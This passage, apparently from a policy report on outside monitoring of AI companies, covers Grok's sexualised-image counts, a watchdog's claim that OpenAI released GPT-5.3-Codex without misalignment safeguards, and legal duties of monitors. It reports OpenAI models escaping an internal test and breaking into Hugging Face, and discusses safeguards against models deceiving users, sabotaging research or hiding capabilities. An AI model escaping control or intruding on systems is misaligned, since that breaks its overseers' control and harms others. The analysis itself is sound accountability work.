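AI Forensics then measured again and found that fewer than 10% of the images in its sample from 13 and 14 January showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. Because the same group was counting the same thing, this is good evidence that Grok's output on X had changed, but weaker evidence about the cause. The share had already fallen by the time X announced the wider ban, so X may have installed the safeguard before announcing it, or paying users may have wanted different pictures. Grok's separate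 website and app could still produce far more explicit images than the account on X.

The New York Times and CCDH published the largest counts on 22 January, one to two weeks after X introduced its restrictions, so the counts cannot have caused the restrictions. They may have helped persuade the Commission to open its formal investigation on 26 January. But the Commission had been securing X's internal documents since at least 8 January, so the counts were probably not the original reason for the investigation.

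AI Forensics' role in bringing about the restrictions is less clear. Its report was the first large-scale analysis, and Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reported its figures alongside the news of Ofcom's investigation. But that week X also faced angry victims, a French investigation, Oh's count, and a British deadline that fell within a day of the first restriction. The threat of regulation explains the timing at least as well as the report does. AI Forensics' own contribution was probably to replace scattered screenshots with a figure for the share of Grok's output that such images made up, which made it much harder to describe them as isolated misuse.

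### What followed

Later tests showed that the repair was incomplete. An early February entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), summarises Reuters investigations that found Grok still making sexualised images of people without their consent. According to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026), it did so even when the user said that the person had not consented. Months later, WIRED found explicit images of famous women among the public creations of Grok's image generator. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that xAI removed the links WIRED had found, though critics thought the company's permissive rules left it open to hosting more such images.

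The formal process has been much slower. According to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), Ofcom gathers evidence, issues a provisional decision if it believes X broke the rules, hears X's response, and then makes a final decision. It can order X to fix the problem and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. In October 2026, nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not decided whether to issue a provisional decision.

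The investigation still had some effect. While using its formal powers to collect evidence, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified adult owner could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed this. Ofcom had no power to investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images, because of gaps in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. But SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) restricted sexual images there for British users after discussions with the regulator. A company may well make such changes to stay on good terms with a regulator that has power over its other products.

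The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before doing so (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. In one, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The investigation was still open in early December.

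Vergnolle worries that if the Commission can't enforce the DSA against such plainly illegal content, it has little hope of enforcing it against disinformation or addictive design. That seems right about formal penalties, but X made its main changes within ten days of AI Forensics' report, before Ofcom or the Commission had ruled. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok between X's two restrictions, but most of the pressure probably came from publicity and from investigations that were still open. That pressure led X to make a partial repair, with hardly any explanation. X has still not publicly explained why it released the feature without effective safeguards, and a ruling from Ofcom or the Commission may be the only way to get that explanation.

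### Why the counts differ

The three main estimates describe overlapping periods and can look contradictory.

| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Period of those images | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
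| Share | 53% | 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They applied the resulting 41% to the 4.4 million images that Grok had posted in nine days. CCDH used an AI tool to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images and counted 12,995 as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation that applies this share to a total of 4.6 million images over eleven days.

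The two organisations nearly agree on how many images Grok made, so almost the whole gap between the New York Times's 1.8 million and CCDH's 3.0 million comes from what each counted. Applying the newspaper's 41% to CCDH's total of 4.6 million gives 1.9 million. The newspaper counted only women and called its estimate conservative. CCDH included men and children, and its definition covered any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an image of a man in swimming trunks would qualify.

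AI Forensics' figure also includes men. Since 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%. The similarity is partly coincidence, because most of the period AI Forensics covered came before the surge and "minimal attire" isn't the same as "sexualised". Still, it suggests that the estimates conflict much less than the headlines did. TechSpot reports a higher estimate than any of these from Oh, who put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85%.

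Sampling error explains almost none of the disagreement between CCDH and the New York Times. CCDH's 65% figure comes from 20,000 random images, so its margin of sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points, which puts the total between 2.97 and 3.03 million.

Chance matters more for the rarer images. CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample, and each sampled image represents about 231 on X, which gives the published estimate of about 23,000. A count of rare events typically varies between samples by about its square root, here 10, and statisticians usually allow twice that in each direction. The sample could easily have contained 81 to 121 such images, so the total could be roughly 19,000 to 28,000. This range doesn't include mistakes in judging age. In a sample of the same size, Bouchaud checked by hand the images that the model had marked as showing minors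 and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire. Bouchaud's earlier period and different definition probably account for much of the difference.

None of the totals measures consent. Engadget notes that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total of three million includes both altered photos of real people and pictures of people who don't exist. Other writers have also overstated the certainty of the numbers when repeating them. Vergnolle refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's figure was the middle of a range. It also counted sexualised images of likely children, which might not all meet a legal definition of abuse material.

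Holyrood reports that 29 of the 101 images of children CCDH identified were still public on X on 15 January. This much smaller number may be more useful to a regulator, because British law requires platforms to remove illegal content swiftly once they become aware of it, and Ofcom can ask X what happened to each of the 29 posts.

### A finding built from documents

The Midas Project, an American group that watches AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law after comparing what the company had promised with what it reported doing. The group did not test any of OpenAI's models.

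The law, California's SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Each company decides what its framework contains and may change it later. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called this a low floor and thought it made a violation especially embarrassing.

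A company that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, since the law gives private parties no right to sue over non-compliance. The Midas Project could therefore pursue its accusation legally only through the Attorney General, who was free to ignore it.

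The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical, and OpenAI treated this model as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that a High rating required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived its users, sabotaged research or hid what it could do. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

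OpenAI itself provided the best evidence for the accusation. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, describes a system that monitors how staff use the model. The monitoring is asynchronous, so it can't stop harm as it happens, and OpenAI conceded that it would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that internal use of a dangerous model calls for.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not yet required. It wrote in a note in the same system card that it had recently realised its framework was ambiguous and could be read as requiring them for High cybersecurity capability alone. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in this sense, and a spokesperson told Nolan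 that the company's internal experts had confirmed this.

The disagreement is partly about what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was unambiguous. Calvin had an interest in seeing the law enforced, but OpenAI had itself admitted that readers could take the text the way the Midas Project did. In OpenAI's favour, it published the note with the model, before the accusation, so it did not invent its reading in response. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing a model that might break it. This is persuasive, because a published promise gives outsiders little protection if the company can decide what it means when it releases the model.

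The other question is whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card contains further evidence of autonomy, since American government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of work.

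OpenAI also applied two different standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because it couldn't rule the capability out. For autonomy, it treated a lack of evidence as enough reason to go without the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have been required even under its own reading of the framework. This inconsistency makes the case strong enough to deserve an official answer, though it doesn't prove a violation of SB 53, because the law holds a company to the framework it wrote and not to the most cautious version of it.

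No public answer has come. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Outsiders had detected the alleged violation and published their accusation, the press had covered it, and the company had given a fairly detailed reply. The accusation then reached the Attorney General's office, which alone could impose a penalty and doesn't have to explain a decision to do nothing.

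The argument revived in July, after OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. In a second article, on whether those models had crossed OpenAI's own limits, Nolan (2026) quotes Johnston asking where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. The intrusion involved newer models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February. But the newer models reportedly worked independently for days, so OpenAI would find it very hard to defend them as it defended GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

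Johnston also thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. He acknowledged that this was disputable, since the definition refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models met the definition, but promised a technical report after its review.

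The intrusion drew a much bigger response than the February accusation, although SB 53 played little part in that response. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI afterwards asked for a stricter law and began to rewrite its own safety rules. In September California's Attorney General opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a second-hand account of Politico's reporting. That month state lawmakers told Mission Local that it was unclear whether AI companies were following state law. The Midas Project had raised the same question seven months earlier, but could not point to a victim.

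### Whether naming companies changes their systems

The classic evidence is the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, which tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. The researchers used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies before publishing them with the companies named.

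Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini went back to see what had happened. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019) they describe running the same photographs through the three products again in August 2018, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
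| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their errors on this group fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. *Gender Shades* was also available to Amazon and Kairos, which it did not name, but their products still performed about as badly as the named companies' products had at the start. This suggests that a company responds more to being named than to learning that its industry has a problem.

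The comparison has a serious gap, however, because the first audit didn't test Amazon and Kairos, so nobody knows whether they had improved too. The researchers also compared only five companies and didn't assign them to groups at random, so other differences between the companies could explain the result. For example, Microsoft may have had more engineers to spare than Kairos. IBM's remaining error rate was also not much lower than Kairos's. And because the second audit used the same photographs as the first, the named companies may have improved on well-lit official portraits without improving as much on blurry images from a security camera.

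Research on workplace safety has a stronger design and points to a wider effect. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) studied press releases in which the American workplace safety agency named employers it had penalised. The agency issued them only for penalties above a certain amount, so Johnson could compare what happened around cases just above and just below that amount. Other workplaces nearby improved their compliance after a press release, and Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. But the agency could also inspect and fine those workplaces, and Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were also worried about how their own workers would react. A charity that names a chatbot company has no inspectors, so its findings may have less effect on other companies.

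In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed audits by regulators, journalists, academics, campaigners, law firms and consultants, and concluded that only some had led to the accountability the auditors wanted. *Gender Shades* is famous partly because it worked, so it would be a mistake to treat it as typical.

AI Forensics' two measurements of Grok are more recent evidence of the same kind, and show a large fall in the behaviour that the monitor had measured and published. AI Forensics did not measure other image generators over the same fortnight, so it lacked even the imperfect comparison group that Raji and Buolamwini had. Unlike the facial analysis study, however, its measurements could show differences between channels offering the same capability. xAI offered several, and its account on X, where everyone could see the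 pictures, improved first and most visibly.

A monitor that tests many products could get much better evidence of how publication affects them by publishing the results for a random half and retesting them all six months later. CCDH might have done this with the ten chatbots it tested for help with planning violence, but it would have had to withhold findings of dangerous failures in some products that teenagers were using every day.

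## Whether outside monitoring lets companies and regulators do less

Outside monitoring could leave the public worse protected if companies and regulators cut their own monitoring in response, which economists call substitution, or crowding out. Because outside monitors find some failures at no cost to the company, the company and its regulator may each spend less on looking for failures. If these cuts cause more failures to go unnoticed than outside monitors newly detect, total detection falls.

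Suppose a chatbot has 100 serious failures and the company's own testers find 80 of them. A charity then finds ten, including five that the testers missed, which brings the total to 85. If the company then shrinks its testing team and finds only 70, and five of the charity's ten are still new, the total drops to 75, which is fewer than the 80 the company found before the charity began.

### Testing the premises

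Companies don't pay for tests that outsiders run, but the findings can bring bad publicity. X paid nothing for several outside counts of Grok's sexualised images, but those counts made headlines around the world. When a company's own engineers find the same fault, they can fix it without that publicity.

Outside findings can replace internal work only where both would catch the same failures. A charity with a public account, for example, can't replace Anthropic's search of its own test records. Reports from people do matter. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But that figure covers all human reports, so the share from unpaid outsiders could be far smaller. To measure the overlap, a researcher would need a company's list of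 confirmed failures, showing who found each one first and whether internal tests would have caught it anyway.

The company must also be able to count on outside monitors to keep testing. If a charity tests a model in March, the company still doesn't know whether anyone will test the model's replacement in June, and many monitors can't promise to return because their funding is temporary. The clearest evidence that a company was relying on outside monitoring would be internal emails or budget papers that gave it as a reason for a cut.

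A company that could rely on outside monitors might not reduce its own testing. A good study would compare the company's testing hours on each product before and after a monitor announced that it would watch only some of them. Economists have studied similar questions about regulators in pollution control.

### Evidence from pollution and road building

American environmental laws let citizens sue polluters. Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, tried to isolate the effect of these suits on regulators and found that they led regulators to monitor more but impose significantly fewer sanctions. Regulators therefore left some of the punishment to citizens, but not the inspection. An earlier model, from Langpap's *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (2007), suggests why. The regulator in the model uses its full power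 when a citizen suit is likely to bring only a small penalty, and relies more on the suits as the expected penalty rises. A charity that tests chatbots can't impose a penalty or, under California's SB 53, sue for non-compliance, so a regulator has much less reason to leave punishment to it.

Citizen complaints about pollution are a closer parallel to what AI monitors do. *Environmental citizen complaints*, by Colmer, Evans and Shimshack, analysed more than 130,000 complaints in Texas and found that sharp increases in official monitoring accompanied them. Their 2023 summary, *In brief... How citizens help expose environmental wrongdoing*, adds that complaints were far more likely than routine investigations to uncover harm to the local environment. But a bad leak may prompt both complaints and inspections without one causing the other, and the findings don't show what happened at plants that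 nobody complained about. *Citizen Complaints, Regulator Behavior, and Air Pollution Emissions* (Shimshack and Evans, 2017) raised the possibility that complaints only redirect inspectors, with no detectable change in compliance. It proposed using the wind to test whether complaints have a causal effect, since the wind affects who smells the fumes but plausibly not how the plant operates.

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in China that randomly selected which plants would face complaints about their emissions. Sensors at 24,620 major plants report hourly emissions to regulators and the public, and volunteers complained when a selected plant broke the limits. Private complaints to the regulator or the company cut later violations by about 25%. Public complaints on the social network Weibo, in nearly the same words,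 cut them by more than 60%. Adding ten "likes" and "shares" to a post raised the chance of an on-site investigation by nearly 65%.

The researchers also exposed 95% of plants to possible complaints in some cities and 70% in others, to see whether regulators would neglect the remaining plants. The remaining plants did no worse in the cities with more complaints, so regulators had not simply shifted enforcement from one plant to another. The experiment is less informative about monitoring, because the sensors kept running throughout, whereas an AI company has much more freedom to decide what it measures.

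In Indonesia, volunteers seem to have done less monitoring when the government did more. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reported an experiment on more than 600 village road projects. Raising the share of projects that the government audited from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, while encouraging villagers to monitor the work had little average effect. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined the experiment and found that villagers' participation had a large effect on projects without an audit and none on those with one. They argue that credible official monitoring can discourage citizens from taking part. A stronger AI regulator might likewise discourage some outside monitors.

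A regulator might even inspect less often on purpose, to push private parties to inspect more. *On the interplay of public and private law enforcement with multiple victims* (Feess, 2024) models a violation that harms several parties, any one of whom could prevent the harm by detecting it. Each inspects too little because the others share the benefit. The agency may counter this by inspecting less, but in the model that adds at most one private inspector.

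### When outside findings make a company look harder

The opposing argument is that outside monitors make neglect riskier for companies, so a company that expects a newspaper to expose a failure has good reason to find it first. But if an outsider reports the failure privately and asks for nothing in return, the company gets free testing and can employ fewer testers of its own. The effect therefore depends on whether a failure does the company more harm when an outsider finds it than when it goes unnoticed.

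Sidhu and colleagues think public incident databases put pressure on AI providers to monitor their systems well, although they don't think the databases can replace that monitoring. The gap between public and private complaints in China fits this view. So does Johnson's study of American workplace safety, in which nearby employers improved their compliance after the agency named an offender. But a company can also reduce its risk of exposure by making itself harder to watch, as X did when it restricted researchers' access to data. Other companies have probably noticed that The Midas Project built its accusation against OpenAI largely from OpenAI's own system card, and they may publish less as a result.

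The threat of bad publicity should outweigh a company's incentive to cut its own monitoring when the outside monitor names the company, readers can check the evidence, someone can punish the company, and the company can't predict the next test. A company is more likely to let outside monitoring replace its own when outsiders report privately, return on a known schedule and look for the same failures as its staff. At present, a large AI company would take a big risk by cutting its testing because of outside monitors, since they see so little of its system and tend to announce their findings to the press. In some places the law also requires the company to monitor its own systems. A regulator with few staff and no such publicity to fear is probably more likely to rely on outside monitors.

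### Oversight by inspection and oversight by complaint

Legislators may have sensible reasons to leave monitoring to others. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways in which the US Congress oversees government agencies (quoted in Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2021, *Congressional Oversight Manual*). In "police patrol" oversight, such as annual budget hearings, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative to find and discourage violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violations and seek a remedy.

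McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators would rather respond to complaints than patrol for problems. According to Magazinnik's lecture notes, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, their argument assumes that members of Congress want re-election, and so want credit for solving problems and as little blame as possible. Patrols are expensive and take up time on matters no voter cares about. Complaints show legislators what voters care about, and interest groups pay for the monitoring. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress was not neglecting oversight, even though it did little direct inspection.

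This is a good argument for using complaints, but it depends on the procedures Congress creates to give complainants access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court. A charity that tests a chatbot usually has neither. A legislature that relies on such charities without giving them these rights has adopted only the easier part of this system.

Complaints don't reveal harms that victims can't notice. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening system sees only the rejection, and would need data on thousands of other applicants to recognise the bias. People who benefit from a mistake rarely complain either. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) gives the example of students, who protest about unexpectedly low grades but not unexpectedly high ones. Similarly, a user may thank a chatbot for praising a bad business plan.

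Other victims notice the harm but cannot report it. A young child or a person with dementia may be unable to explain what a companion chatbot did, and a family may discover it only after a death. Wilhelm and colleagues cite the delays at American veterans' hospitals as an example of complaint-based oversight. Congress investigated and passed legislation after CNN and the hospitals' own inspector general reported on the delays, but by then veterans had died waiting for care.

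The people who complain also have their own interests, since they are usually the people a decision affects, and Bawn (1994) points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that their reports therefore aren't necessarily credible. An organised group often has the expertise to understand a decision and a reputation to protect, while an unorganised one must spend resources to learn what happened. Cameron and Gordon warn that someone who complains about every marginal fault may teach officials to ignore the complaints. Regular inspections of a random sample would cover people who never complain, and Olken's audits show that official inspection can work well.

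### When every watcher expects another to report

More watchers don't guarantee that one of them will report a failure. Suppose several researchers notice that a chatbot encourages eating disorders. All of them want the company to fix it, but writing a report takes a week and may provoke a legal threat, so each would prefer someone else to do it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analysed such situations as a game.

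Each of *N* people gains a benefit *U* if at least one of them reports. Anyone who reports loses *K*, which is smaller than *U*. Each person decides without knowing what the others choose. Let *q* be the probability that any one person stays silent.

A person who reports is certain to receive *U* − *K*. A person who stays silent receives *U* unless the other *N* − 1 people also stay silent, which happens with probability *q*^(*N*−1). The expected gain from silence is therefore *U*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)). In a symmetric mixed equilibrium, everyone reports with the same probability and nobody can gain by changing it, so reporting and silence must be equally attractive:

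*U* − *K* = *U*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1))

This simplifies to *q*^(*N*−1) = *K*/*U*, so *q* = (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*N*−1)). The chance that all *N* people stay silent is *q*^*N*, or (*K*/*U*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). If reporting costs a fifth of what each person gains, the results are:

| Watchers | Chance that any one stays silent | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |
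| 100 | 98% | 20% |

Each extra watcher makes the others less willing to act, which more than cancels the benefit of having another person who might report. The expected number of reports is about 1.6 with either two watchers or a hundred. The game also has equilibria in which one person always reports and the rest never do, but Diekmann (1993) notes that groups usually can't reach these without coordination. Monitors could coordinate by agreeing who will test which chatbot.

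Several of the game's assumptions fit real monitors badly. A journalist who breaks a story gains a reputation, and a charity may gain donors. If that private reward outweighs the burden of reporting, the dilemma disappears and everyone wants to report first. This probably explains why so many of the posts the Loss of Control Observatory collected were about the same deleted emails. A post takes almost no effort and may attract a large audience. Repeating last year's test of a chatbot takes far more work and rarely makes news, so the dilemma describes that kind of work better.

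Monitors can also see what others have published. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, shows that people who can observe one another must decide how long to wait, hoping somebody else will go first, even though they lose something by waiting. One report is often not enough, as the effect of a few extra "likes" in China suggests. A second study that confirms the first may persuade a regulator to act.

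Sharing the burden doesn't necessarily ensure that someone acts. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, found that when many people may volunteer but only one has to do the work, the chance of nobody acting still rises with the size of the group. This prediction doesn't hold for every large group, however, and *Let George Do It* observes that it is easy to find some that have overcome free riding.

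### Safeguards with the same blind spot

Even monitors who all do their best may miss the same failure. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) examined the plan to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and warned that it could backfire. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes at length Sagan's description of three ways this can happen.

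An added component can cause a failure that disables all the others. In Sagan's example, 40% of engine failures on an aircraft also destroy the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. If each engine had a 10% chance of failing (unrealistically high, but chosen to keep the arithmetic simple), a plane with one engine would crash 10% of the time. Two engines would reduce this to 8.2%, but three would raise it to 11.5%, because each new engine is another possible source of fire.

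Unlike engines, people also know when they have backups, and this can change how they behave. Guards may relax because they expect other guards to stay alert, which is another example of the volunteer's dilemma. Managers may take bigger risks, which Sagan thought helped to explain the 1986 Challenger disaster. Managers had wanted to postpone the space shuttle's launch, but they changed their minds after an official reminded them that a second rubber seal would hold if the first one failed. The cold disabled both seals. An AI company could make a similar mistake by releasing a feature early because it expects users to report anything its testers missed.

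According to Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundant parts, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a guard force, adding guards made security worse when some were infiltrators, while slack alone made the force inefficient. Overconfidence alone didn't reduce security, but it made the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. These results depend on the equations chosen for the simulation. Outside monitors don't usually sabotage each other, so the more realistic danger is that an extra one adds almost nothing.

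Several monitors may catch few more failures than one would if they all use the same AI model to classify a chatbot's outputs. Suppose each monitor misses 20% of the failures in the material it collects. If their mistakes are independent, three monitors examining the same material will all miss only 0.8% of failures (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they use the same model with the same instructions, they may all miss nearly the same 20%. Even if only half of each monitor's misses come from the model's blind spots, about 10% of failures will go undetected however many monitors there are. Their matching results will also look like independent confirmation.

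The problem is worse if the company also uses that model to screen its chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers use automated classifiers to check conversations as they happen and afterwards. An outside monitor is most useful for finding what those checks missed, but if it uses the same classifier, it will tend to miss the same things.

Using models from different companies should help, although models that learned from similar data may share some blind spots. People can also read a random sample of what the classifier discarded, but that takes a lot of reading. The Loss of Control Observatory's first filter discarded about 3.2 million posts. By the rule of three, someone who read 3,000 of them at random and found no real incident would still have to allow for up to about 3,200 missed posts, more than three times the number that the observatory's classifier scored as credible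 evidence.

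## What duties a monitor takes on by choosing to watch

If a charity never tests a chatbot, few people would say it has wronged the users the chatbot harms, and American and English courts would generally agree. But a charity that chooses to monitor a chatbot can acquire duties in four ways: by starting the work, announcing it, learning of a danger, or letting other people rely on it. These often happen together, but any of them can happen alone, and each requires something different of the charity.

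### How a volunteer acquires duties

Starting a task can create a duty even if nobody else knows the task has begun. Suppose a walker finds a man with a broken leg beside a busy path and carries him to an empty hut, out of the rain. Other people would have found him on the path, but nobody will look in the hut, so the walker can no longer just go home. Similarly, a charity that collects teenagers' private conversations with a chatbot has to keep them secure, whether or not it publishes anything, because they could embarrass or endanger the teenagers.

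An announcement that someone will monitor a system can create a duty before any work begins, because other people may rely on it. If a resident promises to test the hallway smoke alarm every month, the neighbours may stop testing it that same day. An announcement can also mislead people after the monitoring stops. Suppose a charity runs a public status page with a light that turns green when a chatbot passes the day's safety tests. If the money runs out in June and the tests stop but the light stays green, parents who visit the page in July will wrongly believe that the chatbot passed that day's tests, even though the charity has published nothing new.

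Learning of a danger can create a moral duty even for someone who has promised nothing. A hiker who sees that a flood has swept away a footbridge, on a route that others will walk after dark, ought to report it. A researcher who reads donated conversations and finds a user planning suicide that night is in a similar position. The duty is limited to warning someone who can act, and doesn't require the hiker to inspect other bridges or the researcher to read more conversations. In most situations, knowledge alone creates no legal duty to warn.

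A monitor can take on a duty without announcing it, because other people come to rely on its watching. Suppose a volunteer lifeguard watches an otherwise unguarded beach every Saturday, and parents start reading instead of watching their children. If the lifeguard leaves early one afternoon without telling anyone, the children are in more danger than if the lifeguard had never come, because their parents would have been watching them. The lifeguard is free to leave, but must tell the parents first. Similarly, if a charity publishes chatbot tests every month and finds that a school has stopped running its own because it relies on them, the charity owes the school a warning before it stops publishing.

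### The American law of undertakings

American courts have often turned to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law on civil wrongs written by the judges, lawyers and academics of the American Law Institute. Many state courts have adopted parts of it, though it isn't legislation. Under Section 323, anyone who undertakes a service, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person must take reasonable care. They are liable for physical harm to that person if their carelessness increased the risk or if the person was harmed by relying on them. Section 324A extends a similar duty to third parties, such as the pupils of a school that receives the service.

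Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* divides a claim under section 324A into five elements. Suppose a charity promises a school district free weekly tests of a tutoring chatbot for dangerous replies to distressed pupils. After a month it stops testing but keeps reporting that the chatbot passed. The chatbot then encourages a pupil to self-harm, and the pupil suffers serious injuries.

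The family must first show that the charity undertook a service for someone else. It did, and working for free is no defence. But the charity's duty extends only to what it promised to do. The Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that a company that had installed and sold paint pumps, and given workers basic training in operating them, owed those workers no wider duty to train them in safety. By the same reasoning, the charity would have no duty to check whether the chatbot leaks pupils' addresses. A plan that a group keeps to itself may not be an undertaking. In *Cunningham v Braum's Ice Cream*, a Kansas case about a tornado, a shop's internal emergency plan was not an undertaking to warn its customers, who had not relied on it.

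The service must also be one that the charity should have recognised as necessary to protect others. Testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm clearly qualifies, while comparing how well chatbots write essays would not. The charity must also have failed to take reasonable care. Reporting passes for tests it never ran is an obvious failure, but missing a rare fault in a well-run test might not be. Courts have had to draw that line for inspectors in other fields.

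That failure must have caused physical harm, which it may have done here. The family would still have to show that honest reports would have led the district to withdraw the chatbot in time. *Duty Under Negligent Breach of Contract Claims* (Bittakis, 2014) explains that the limit to physical harm keeps most contract disputes out of this area of law. The limit would also exclude many of the harms that people report from AI because they aren't physical, such as when a biased system rejects a job applicant or someone loses their savings on a chatbot's advice.

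Finally, the family must prove at least one of three further conditions, one of which is that the charity's carelessness increased the risk. This is hard to prove against a monitor, because a test that misses a fault usually leaves the chatbot as dangerous as before. It would be easier if the charity had published a list of prompts that defeat the chatbot's safeguards and pupils had used them.

The family could also try to show that the charity had taken over a duty the district owed to the pupil. A school district probably has to take reasonable care over the software it gives to children. If the district handed that job to the charity, and the charity accepted, the family may not need to prove that the risk rose. A group that tests the same chatbot on its own initiative, alongside the district's checks, probably hasn't taken over the district's duty.

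The remaining condition is that the district or the pupil relied on the charity. If the district cancelled its own tests because it trusted the charity's reports, that reliance is probably the family's best argument.

Most outside monitors publish for everyone and promise nothing to anyone in particular. This puts them in a much safer position than a charity that writes to a worried parent to say it tests their child's chatbot every week. The Kansas Court of Appeals made a similar distinction for a state social services agency in *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*. The agency owes its duty to investigate reports of child abuse to the public at large, not to individuals, but it can take on a duty to an individual through an agreement or some other positive act. The charity might take on a duty to the parent in the same way by sending that letter.

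### A promise to monitor a party

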